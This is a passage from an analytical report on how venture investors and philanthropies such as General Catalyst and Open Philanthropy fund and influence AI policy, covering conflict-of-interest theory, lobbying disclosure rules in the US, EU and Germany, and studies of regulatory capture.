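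The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) linked this money to the White House. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, nearly all of the centre's funding. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

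Buchanan became a main architect of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those controls. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that borrowed AI staff might be shaping policy for "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked the RAND Corporation, which Matheny now runs, for his comment but printed none. The newspaper also conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so ties to a donor do not show that the donor dictated anyone's views.

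The details weaken the accusation. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time at the White House. (The Schmidt Futures arrangement is more troubling in this respect.) Open Philanthropy also began funding CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have made its first grants to protect an investment in the company.

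However, the export controls probably helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to train good models. The public has a fair reason to ask questions when an official and a think tank share a funder who owns part of a company that gains from the official's policy. This is true whether the funder wants more regulation or less. EPIC, which wants stricter rules, and Cruz, who accused AI companies of pushing an anti-competitive agenda, made very similar complaints about different billionaires.

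Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. He can no longer profit personally if Anthropic succeeds, but the charity will have more to give away. If the stake doubled in value, the gain would be five times CSET's grants from 2019 to 2021. A funder who cares mainly about influencing policy may value a larger charitable budget almost as much as private wealth.

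Other foundations have smaller stakes. Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together invested $5 million in Anthropic around 2024, and the stake has risen in value to roughly $150 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. The investment also gave them a better view of the industry, which could improve their policy work. Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's outgoing head, is setting up an investor network and fund that will call for "sensible regulatory guardrails" and invest in companies that audit algorithms or detect deepfakes. The fund would gain if governments made audits compulsory.

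It is much less clear how stricter rules would affect Anthropic's value. A law that required every large developer to test its models would cost Anthropic money, but it could improve the company's position if Anthropic already ran most of the tests and its competitors did not. A law with a high revenue threshold would burden Anthropic and exempt its smallest rivals. A long ban on training more capable models would almost certainly make Anthropic's shares worth less, so a foundation that held shares and funded a campaign for such a ban would be acting against its own financial interest.

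### The arrangements compared

Advice that would cost the funder money deserves somewhat more trust for that reason, though it can still be bad advice. Outsiders can apply this test only if they know what the funder owns. They know roughly what Andreessen Horowitz owns, because the firm invests openly and its founders' largest donations are on record. Schmidt's commission withheld the full list of his holdings. A foundation's shares in a private company may become public only when a journalist asks about them or the foundation chooses to disclose them.

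| | Andreessen Horowitz | Eric Schmidt | Joe Lonsdale | Philanthropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | In-house team, plus super PACs and an affiliated nonprofit | Federal commission, then a private organisation | Nonprofit institute | Grant-makers and the research centres they fund |
| Source of money | The firm and its founders, with the Brockmans and others for Leading the Future | The government, then a Schmidt family fund | Donations | Moskovitz and Tuna, and foundations' own funds |
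| Financial stake | Many AI companies | Defence and AI companies | Venture investments | Shares in Anthropic, and AI auditing companies in Kubzansky's planned fund |
| Policy aims | Light regulation and one national rulebook | More federal AI spending to compete with China | State legislation, and a national AI rulebook through Leading the Future | Often stricter AI rules |
| Public disclosure | Lobbying reports and super PAC donors, but not the nonprofit's donors | Open meetings after a lawsuit, but not his financial disclosure | Annual return, which can leave out donors' names | Many grants, but not always the funder's shares |
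| Effect on the funder's holdings | Probably raises their value | Probably raises the value of defence companies | Depends on the bill | Unclear for safety rules, probably positive for chip export controls |

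## When is this a conflict of interest, and what must be disclosed?

An investor who pays for policy work has a financial interest in it. This becomes a conflict of interest only when the investor or the people it pays also have a duty, meaning that somebody relies on them for a judgement that is supposed to serve interests other than their own. The General Catalyst Institute owes officials little beyond honesty when it lobbies openly for its parent firm, but much more when it publishes a study that they are meant to trust. The disclosure rules in Washington, Brussels and Berlin mostly cover lobbying, where the interest is already fairly easy to see.

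### Duty, interest and risk

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a Harvard political philosopher who developed it for medicine. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, records that Thompson described a conflict in 1993 as conditions in which a secondary interest "tends" to influence professional judgement unduly. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, made the risk more explicit by defining a conflict as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk of such influence.

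The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare, sound research or, for an official, the duties of public office. The secondary interest is usually money, but it can also be a promotion or a favour to a friend. Thompson considers most secondary interests legitimate. He thinks rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, not because it corrupts people more.

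A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest when she prescribes its drug, even if every prescription is correct. Thompson argues that the conflict is a fact about her situation and implies nothing about her character, so she has it even if she would never let money influence her. Investigating her motives would be intrusive and would probably fail, because people don't fully know their own motives. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* cites research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions.

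Three other things often get the same name:

- **Advocacy** is arguing for a side that everyone knows you are on. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* limits conflicts to people who make expert judgements on behalf of others, and a lobbyist doesn't claim to do that.
- **Bias** is a judgement that really is skewed. It need not involve money, since someone who has spent a career among founders may sincerely overrate their problems.
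- **Corruption** is the abuse of a position for gain, as when an official sells a decision. Thompson treats it as a separate and worse offence.

Conflicts also vary in severity. According to Thompson, influence is more likely when the financial interest is large for the person or institution, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is greater when the decision affects many people and nobody independent reviews it.

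By these tests, the study of EU standards that the institute co-wrote involved a moderate conflict. The firm's direct gain from a delay was probably tiny, perhaps €1.3 million on the earlier estimate, compared with the more than $43 billion it manages according to the World Economic Forum's *General Catalyst*. But the institute's author worked for the firm, a much closer tie than a single grant. The authors also had wide discretion over whom to interview and how to summarise the answers, and their recommendation concerned a law that protects about 450 million people.

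### Four cases

The same investor can have quite different duties depending on the role it is playing.

| Case | Who relies on the judgement | Main duty | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute lobbies openly for its owner | The owner | To represent the owner honestly | Say who is lobbying and for whom |
| The institute publishes research as neutral expertise | Officials and other readers | Accuracy | Name the relevant holdings and let outsiders check the work |
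| An investor sits on a government advisory body | The government | Depends on the appointment | Opposing members, or recusal |
| An official holds a stake or may return to one | The public | To serve the public | Sell the stake or stay out of the decision |

When General Catalyst's institute took seven portfolio companies to the Pentagon, it was acting as their advocate, and officials could balance that by meeting the companies' competitors. But the institute has a conflict of interest if it also offers those officials impartial advice. General Catalyst's promise at launch to be a "trusted partner" to governments encourages officials to rely on it for such advice, so the firm can't fully defend the institute by calling it a lobbyist.

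Readers rely on the institute to choose its sample fairly and to report findings that hurt the portfolio. They usually cannot repeat the interviews. If the institute names the holdings, readers know where to be careful, and giving outsiders the questions and anonymised answers would let them look for problems.

A member's duty on an advisory body depends on the kind of seat she holds. The US government appoints some members as representatives, who speak for an industry or another group, and others as experts, who owe the government their own best judgement. A venture investor appointed as a representative is doing her job when she argues for startups, but the government should also appoint people who will argue against her. An investor appointed as an expert should withdraw from questions that would affect her portfolio.

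The official's duty is the strictest because she makes the decision. Suppose a partner leaves a venture firm for government but keeps 5 percent of a fund's carried interest, the 20 percent of profits that goes to the partners. A rule that cut the fund's profits by $100 million would cost the partners $20 million. Her share of that loss would be $1 million, several times a senior official's salary. She could sell listed shares in a day, but a share of the profits of a private ten-year fund is much harder to sell. Even if she does sell it, she may hope to return to the firm, and a decision that ruined its largest investment would probably hurt her chances.

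### What US law requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to organisations that employ lobbyists and spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both thresholds apply from 2025 to 2028. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of her working time on lobbying over three months, which is 104 hours for someone who works 40 hours a week. A venture firm's chief executive who worked those hours could spend 100 of them lobbying senators, and the firm would not have to list her as a lobbyist in its report.

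Testimony to a committee and answers to an agency's public call for comments don't count as lobbying contacts, so most of the institute's known American output falls outside the Act. This exemption is reasonable because comments and testimony usually become public anyway. A bigger gap is that lobbyists don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for.

Witnesses at House hearings must disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and directorships or similar positions in organisations with an interest in the subject. They don't have to list investments. In his written testimony on AI regulation, Bhargava named nine of General Catalyst's more than 800 companies and called them a "small sampling". Anthropic and Mistral were not among the nine, but he mentioned both at the hearing. He therefore told the subcommittee more than the rule required,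 but the committee could not ensure that a less forthcoming investor would do the same.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers many groups that advise federal agencies. It requires a fair balance of viewpoints and, generally, open meetings and public records. It doesn't apply when an official talks to investors one at a time or at an event an investor hosts. Experts on these committees usually disclose their finances to the government in confidence, so the public may learn little about those finances, as the dispute over Eric Schmidt's holdings showed.

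For officials in the executive branch there is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars them from taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. The ban also covers the interests of an organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job or has already arranged one. It has three important limits for venture investors:

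- A particular matter has to focus on specific parties or on an identifiable group, such as the developers of large AI models. A plan for the whole economy is usually too broad to count.
- An official who merely hopes to rejoin her old firm, and has discussed nothing with it, has no arrangement that the statute covers.
- The government can grant a waiver if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. For members of advisory committees, it can also do so if it needs their expertise enough to outweigh the conflict.

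David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received waivers that let him work on both subjects while keeping some related investments. A waiver can be sensible when an official's remaining stake is small. But it lets colleagues decide whether to set a rule aside, and they may badly want the official to take the job.

None of these laws requires most charities to name their donors publicly, and a charity that publishes AI policy research without lobbying won't appear in the lobbying database either.

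### What the EU and Germany require

The EU's Transparency Register had 17,269 organisations in spring 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU. Registered organisations disclose their spending, their staff and the subjects they follow. Registration is generally voluntary, but more than 1,400 European Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish the meetings, with minutes. Before December 2024, only commissioners, their advisers and directors-general had to publish their meetings, according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025).

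Members of the European Parliament and their assistants also have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but they may still meet lobbyists who are not registered. According to Transparency International EU, the old rules required only members with leading roles on a file or committee to publish meetings. The wider duty has produced far more data, but the records show only that a lobbyist had access, not whether the meeting changed anyone's mind.

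A citizen who wants to know what happened at a meeting can request the documents. *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act (2024)* records one such request to the Commission, which had 15 working days to reply and released some of the papers. Requests work much better if the Commission has already disclosed the meeting, because people are unlikely to ask for the minutes if they don't know it took place.

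Germany's register covers lobbying of the federal parliament and government. An organisation generally must register if it lobbies regularly or on a long-term basis, or if it makes more than 30 contacts in three months. It must name the specific legislation it wants to influence and upload its main written submissions, which is more than the United States requires. But the register doesn't list individual meetings.

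### Looking up General Catalyst

Anyone tracking General Catalyst's lobbying has to search several databases under several names. The U.S. federal database lists the firm as General Catalyst Group Management, LLC, both as an employer of lobbyists and as a client of the Washington lobbying firm Porterfield, Fettig & Sears. The institute has no separate entry in either role.

General Catalyst signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) on 16 January 2026, presumably for the last quarter of 2025. It listed four lobbyists: Maryam Mujica, the institute's president, and her colleagues Jonathan Clifford, Charlotte Rock and Alex Allaire. People who deal with the institute as a policy adviser are therefore dealing with the firm's registered lobbyists. This is legal, but an official who reads only the institute's reports might not know about the lobbying.

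The report shows how recently the lobbyists left government. Clifford left the House Intelligence Committee in March 2025, and Rock left the Senate Finance Committee in June. General Catalyst noted that Rock did not lobby the Senate, probably because former senior Senate staff are barred from doing so for a year after leaving.

The form has a space for "specific lobbying issues", but for AI the firm wrote "General issues relating to AI". It used similar phrases for defence technology, manufacturing and health care. A reader can't tell whether General Catalyst was asking Congress to override state AI laws, spend more on AI research or do something else.

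The firm listed both houses of Congress but no federal agency. This may well be accurate, because a conversation at a conference isn't necessarily a lobbying contact. But if the report covers that quarter, nothing in it reflects the institute's November 2025 summit, whose announced speakers included an agency head.

#### Brussels

In the EU, MP of the Week's copy of Michael McNamara's meeting log lists the April 2026 meeting on the "Digital Omnibus" and marks General Catalyst as registered. The log gives a date, a subject and a procedure number, but not what anyone said.

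McNamara's log also contains a meeting with Mistral, one with the image-generation company Black Forest Labs and two with Anthropic. All three companies are now in General Catalyst's portfolio, according to the World Economic Forum's profile and BeBeez. Searching the log for General Catalyst would turn up one meeting but not these four. There is no reason to think General Catalyst took part in them, and companies are entitled to speak for themselves. But an investor's views can reach a legislator through several companies, and the log has no field that links companies with a shared investor.

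Even simple searches can go wrong because, as Kergueno points out, members of the Parliament often log an organisation under something other than its official name, and the databases then fail to match. Anthropic appears as registered in December 2024 but as unregistered in November 2025, when the entry calls it "Anthropic AI". Only 49 percent of McNamara's 187 meetings have a match in the register.

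#### Berlin

The German entry is the most detailed of the three but also the hardest to find. It is number R007702, under the name La Famiglia GmbH, care of General Catalyst. La Famiglia, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg's old firm, merged with General Catalyst in 2023. A German who had never heard of the merger would have no reason to search for La Famiglia, though the entry does include General Catalyst's name and web address.

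The company first registered on 14 November 2025, more than eight months after it sent the German parliament a defence paper, its only declared project. One paper probably wouldn't have triggered the duty to register, so the delay is not evidence of a breach. But the delay meant the public could not find the paper in the register while the government was considering a law to speed up military purchasing, which is listed in the entry as the relevant bill.

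La Famiglia declared seven subjects, including EU legislation, arms, industrial policy and technology. None is specifically about AI. Its register entry also lists no project on the AI Act, although Linda Jäck, one of its five lobbyists, co-wrote the standards study. This is probably because the register covers lobbying in Berlin, and the study was aimed at Brussels.

The company told the Bundestag that it lobbies only in its own interest, and that it focuses partly on topics connected to its portfolio companies without deliberately representing any one of them. These statements are compatible, since a venture firm's own interest consists largely of its stakes in those companies. But the entry doesn't list the companies, so a reader can't judge from it what that interest is.

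| What a citizen can learn | US lobbying report | European Parliament log | German register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lobbied | Four people and their former government jobs | The organisation only | Five people |
| How much it cost | A quarterly estimate to the nearest $10,000 | Nothing | €170,001 to €180,000 in 2025, for 1.25 full-time posts |
| Subjects | AI, financial services, manufacturing, defence, health | "Digital Omnibus" | Seven fields, mostly defence and economic policy |
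| Specific request | None | None | A European defence technology programme, with the paper attached |
| Whom they approached | The House and the Senate | One named member, on a given date | The ministries and committees that the paper addressed |
| Stakes in affected companies | None | None | None |

The bottom row is the most important for judging a conflict of interest. Securities filings don't supply the missing information either, because the quarterly report that large American investment managers file covers mainly listed shares. Quiver Quantitative's *General Catalyst Group Management, LLC* shows 12 such holdings, worth about $183 million, at the end of March 2026. That is 0.4 percent of the roughly $45.5 billion the firm manages.

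General Catalyst does not keep its large stakes secret. *From La Famiglia to GC Famiglia* (2025), a piece the firm aimed mainly at founders, says that Europe's "most valuable AI companies" are in its portfolio and names Mistral and Helsing. It also says the firm has "engaged with key nations" on strategic autonomy, but does not name any of them. Founders can therefore easily find out what the firm owns, while readers of its policy work have to look it up, and outsiders cannot find out which governments it has advised on this subject.

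### Does an obvious interest mislead anyone?

The best defence of the institute is that it carries the name of a venture capital firm. Officials know that venture firms own startups and want rules that suit them, so they can discount the institute's advice. On this view, a list of the firm's holdings adds little and may do harm by giving people an excuse to dismiss a good argument because of who made it.

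This is mostly right about open lobbying, because the Pentagon must have known that the institute had not chosen the seven companies at random. It is also right about the filing that the institute labelled as joint work with Transfyr, a portfolio company.

The defence is weaker for research, because other organisations circulate it. A Commission official who reads a summary of the standards study on the OECD's website may not think about General Catalyst at all. Even if she does, she can't tell which way to adjust for the firm's interests unless she knows what it owns. For example, whether an investor wants AI developers or their customers to pay for safety tests depends on its stakes in each.

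### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest can lead advisers to exaggerate more. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers rewarded for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it.

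The people making the estimates did discount this advice, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, so disclosure left the people it was meant to protect slightly worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt that a warning gave them permission.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

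Officials who read a policy paper are in a better position than the people in these experiments, because they can take their time, ask other experts and ignore the paper without offending anyone. The results are more worrying for meetings where an investor discloses his stakes to an official in person. It would be better for the official to get the list of holdings from her own staff beforehand.

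Readers may also not know how much weight to give a disclosure. Jerome Kassirer edited the New England Journal of Medicine when it published an article favourable to diet pills. One of the article's authors turned out to be a consultant to the maker of such a pill. Kassirer told The Carlat Report that even when you know about a financial conflict, "you don't know how to interpret it". Thompson sensibly concludes that disclosure is often necessary but usually insufficient.

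### Which safeguards would work?

The institute could name any portfolio company that a paper mentions, and the handful of holdings that the paper's recommendations would affect most. A list of 800 companies would be useless, because the few important ones would be lost in it. The institute could also say whether those companies would gain or lose, for example "this delay would benefit two companies in which our parent has invested". These disclosures would partly solve Kassirer's problem, since readers would know which claims to check.

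Compulsory disclosure has a precedent. American law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report each year the payments and investment interests they give doctors and teaching hospitals, according to The Hastings Center. Because the companies file the reports, patients don't have to rely on doctors to disclose these ties. A lobbying register could similarly require investment firms to list their largest stakes in each sector on which they lobby. Firms would object that some stakes are confidential, and the rule could reasonably exempt very small or very recent ones.

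A study that interviews companies its sponsor partly owns should identify those companies and report whether the findings change without them. In the standards study, this would have meant setting aside Mistral and Helsing and checking the responses of the other 21 organisations. If most of the 21 still thought the deadline impractical, the ownership would hardly matter. This check takes almost no work and is more useful than a general statement of interests because it deals with the evidence itself.

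General Catalyst could give the institute an independent board, guaranteed funding for several years and the right to publish findings that hurt the firm's portfolio. This would address the conflict more directly than any disclosure, but the firm has less reason to adopt it than any other safeguard, since it advertises the institute to founders as a benefit of taking its money. An easier, partial step would be to separate the research staff from the registered lobbyists. Thompson warns that managing a conflict amounts to permitting it unless someone independent keeps watching, and an advisory board chaired by the firm's chief executive doesn't meet that standard.

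If the institute became a separate nonprofit, it could also keep its donors' names private, so separation would help only if it agreed to publish them.

**Recusal** suits officials and independent experts, and it can be partial. In Thompson's example, a scientist who holds the patent on a drug might be unfit to lead its trial but still be the best person to advise on the dose. An investor on an AI advisory committee could likewise explain the cost of compliance for startups, answer questions and then leave before the members vote. Barring people with conflicts entirely would be a mistake on technical committees, because many of the people who understand the systems work for companies that sell them.

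Any of these rules should state the duty as well as the interest, which even medical policies often fail to do. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined manuals for writing medical guidelines and found that only 19 of the 54 that covered disclosure defined a conflict of interest. *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability* found a definition in only 6 of 45 policies for public committees on medicines in South-East Asia. Most of the definitions left the committee's main duty implicit. The rules for purchasing committees were better because they named the values that should come first, such as economy and equal treatment of bidders.

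Governments could start without waiting for investors. An agency that asks for comments on an AI rule could add one question to its form, asking whether the respondent or its main funder owns stakes in companies the rule would affect, and which ones. Some respondents would answer vaguely, as General Catalyst did on its lobbying report, but the agency's staff would then know whom to ask for details before writing the rule.

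## How much influence do they have?

An investor can have a serious conflict of interest without changing any policy. General Catalyst clearly has access to officials, but there is little evidence that its institute has changed a government's decision, and even less that it has captured a regulator. This is partly because influence is hard to measure. Researchers have also mostly studied large companies, and some of their findings may not apply to venture firms.

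### Access, influence and capture

The economist George Stigler, who made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, was thinking of established companies that obtain strict rules to keep competitors out. More recent definitions also cover industries that obtain weak rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Successful lobbying is therefore not capture if the public gains.

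Some definitions of capture are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, the General Catalyst Institute would capture the Pentagon if it persuaded officials there to test radios against jamming, even though this would be good for nearly everyone. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates claims that need different evidence.

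| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed | General Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials hear from the group | A meeting log, guest list or filing | Well documented |
| Influence | Officials decide something they otherwise would not have | Signs that they changed course because of the group | Possible for the EU delay, but unproven |
| Capture | That influence left the public worse off | Proof of influence, plus an independent case that the policy is harmful | No good evidence |

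The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts disagreed about the rest, which included innovation and legal certainty. Federal preemption of state AI laws could therefore look like good policy to someone who mainly wants faster innovation and like capture to someone who mainly wants to prevent harm.

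### Three ways to measure influence

The easiest way to measure a group's influence is to compare its requests with what the government did, as with the EU's delay or the AI Action Plan. This tends to overstate the group's influence. Suppose an institute makes ten requests and the government grants six, but would have granted five of them anyway. The institute seems to have succeeded 60 percent of the time, but it changed only one decision in ten. The method can also understate influence, because an institute that talks an official out of proposing a rule leaves no outcome to compare.

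Researchers disagree about how much comments on American federal rules matter. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that they did. Computer analyses of very large numbers of comments have found at best a weak link between what commenters request and the final rules.

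Another method is to check whether a group's language appears in a law or in an agency's explanation of it. The main danger is that the lobbyist and the official may both have taken a phrase from an earlier report or court ruling. Quotation can also mislead, because an agency may cite a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, including many they reject, so that their rules will survive a challenge in court.

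The most convincing way to judge influence is to reconstruct the decision from internal documents and interviews. An investigator might find that a draft had a one-year delay on Monday, the official met a lobbyist on Tuesday, and the draft had a two-year delay on Wednesday. But such clear records are rare, and people's accounts are unreliable because an institute's staff have good reason to tell founders that they changed a policy, and officials to say that they made up their own minds.

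### Gifts to nonprofits and comments on rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence of how companies can influence policy through other organisations. It matches about 981,000 comments that organisations made to US federal agencies between 2003 and 2016 with tax filings that list grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. The sample contained 892 companies that had commented on at least one rule, and 11,002 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant from one of the foundations.

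They found three patterns:

1. A gift in the previous year was associated with a 76 percent increase in the chance that the nonprofit would comment on the same rule as the company. If the chance was normally 1 percent, it would rise to 1.76 percent.
2. The nonprofit's comment was more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were, especially in the year after a gift.
3. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company.

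The first result is fairly strong because Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. Companies tend to fund nonprofits that work in their own field, but that alone would not explain why the pair commented together more often just after a gift. The third result is weaker evidence of influence because it concerns the agency's explanation of the rule, and Love's findings suggest that agencies often discuss a comment without acting on it. Bertrand and colleagues conclude only that the company seems to get more attention, "at the very least".

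The pattern has two possible explanations. The worse one is that the nonprofits sell their opinions. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to a children's dentistry association, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to describing the evidence as "unclear". The more innocent explanation is that companies look for nonprofits that already agree with them and fund them so they can speak up.

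Grants can mislead officials even when the recipients say only what they already believed. Suppose five nonprofits favour a rule and five oppose it, and each can afford to comment only if it gets a grant. If a company funds only the five opponents, the agency receives five objections and no support. The agency could correct for this if it knew about the grants, but they are hard to trace. An executive at the chemical company Monsanto once wrote that the key to one such effort was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

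The average company in the sample gave away $9 million a year, of which about $700,000 went to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the company. An earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35 percent of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

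#### Does this apply to an institute inside a firm?

The existing findings on how corporate funding influences policy mostly don't apply to General Catalyst's institute. The influence they describe depends on a hidden tie between the funder and the group it funds, and the institute carries General Catalyst's name. The findings also come from large companies and end in 2016, before most AI policy existed.

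Research by Bertrand and colleagues is more relevant when General Catalyst works through other groups. The firm's grant to the Middle East Institute is an example, though that tie was public. The "Stop the Clock" letter also fits in part, because General Catalyst organised the coalition behind it but did not sign it. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly, so their method would miss much of the money that investors such as Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz have spent on policy work.

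Ownership can create the same problem as a gift. An agency that receives similar letters from a venture firm's institute and ten of the firm's portfolio companies may treat them as eleven independent opinions, though they largely represent one interest. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could adapt the method of *Hall of Mirrors* to check whether a startup's comments become more like a venture firm's after the firm invests in it.

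### What AI policy experts said in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked about AI directly in 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They also checked the answers against evidence from news reports, research and other public material. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

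They showed the experts a list of channels and asked which ones industry was using. The last column of the table adds the closest example involving investors for each channel. Most of these examples came later.

| Channel | Interviews | What industry does | Nearest investor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influences which problems and solutions officials consider | Warnings about a "patchwork" of state laws |
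| Advocacy | 13 | Meets, dines with and lobbies officials | The July 2025 trip to Washington |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funds researchers, which can influence what they study | General Catalyst's grant to the Middle East Institute |
| Information management | 9 | Withholds some facts and promotes others | Introducing officials only to portfolio companies |
| Status | 7 | Benefits from the prestige of technology executives | Chief executives' signatures on the "Stop the Clock" letter |
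| Media capture | 7 | Sponsors coverage and media events | — |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funds candidates or offers officials benefits | Andreessen Horowitz's election spending |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense because the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars, already keeps most competitors out.

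Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology. According to one expert, many elected officials understood the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the firm influenced what officials expected before it spent much money, and comparing requests with outcomes would probably not show this influence.

The table shows how many interviews raised each channel as important, not how well the channel works. The list may have prompted some answers. Seventeen interviews are too few to rank the channels precisely, and Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random. Most importantly, the interviews took place before the General Catalyst Institute existed and before AI investors had put more than $100 million into the midterm elections. Donations would presumably come up much more often today.

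### Newer studies

Three newer studies add to this picture, but none of them measures whether industry changed a decision.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One mechanism is organising small companies to oppose a policy, which is close to what venture firms do when they speak for startups. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

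The counts depend heavily on which articles one reads and who reads them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own discussions, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they selected from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles, their labels had no mechanism in common before they discussed it. One reader labelled a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, both General Catalyst companies, as economic coercion of the German government, but the team later dropped the label. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

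Tran and colleagues tested a more specific worry, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

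This is good evidence against one form of capture, but a citation count is a rough measure of how useful a comment is. A startup's report of what it paid for an audit may be more useful to an agency than a comment with thirty footnotes. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has big advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying and the media, and that many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation whose contents anyone could check.

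### The comments on the AI Action Plan

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied all 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan and read 45 of them closely. Four of the 45 came from venture investors: Andreessen Horowitz, True Ventures, the National Venture Capital Association and the General Catalyst Institute. (Carvão is himself a venture investor and a former IBM executive.)

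In its letter, quoted in part by Carvão and colleagues, the General Catalyst Institute asked for a federal policy that "sets a national standard and preempts state laws", arguing that differing state laws would be particularly hard on startups with limited resources. It also wanted more investment in "AI Centers of Excellence", AI teaching at community colleges and trade schools, and closer coordination between government and business than there has been in modern times. Carvão and colleagues place the institute among the "accelerationists", who want fast development and few rules, but note that it cared more about education and infrastructure than Andreessen Horowitz did.

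They used a language model to sort the rest of the comments and discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of those that remained, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture firms, and 9,318, or 97 percent, from a broad "civil society" group that included private individuals. Hundreds of the comments from that last group were hostile to AI, and some wanted to halt its development, which the Action Plan did not do. The number of comments on each side is therefore a poor guide to influence.

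The sorting is approximate, since two language models that Carvão and colleagues tried agreed on the commenter's general outlook about 85 percent of the time. They published a month before the Action Plan came out, so they could not compare the plan with the requests. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) has since provided software for cleaning up the letters, which should make it easier to compare them with later policies.

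### Matching the Digital Omnibus with lobbyists' requests

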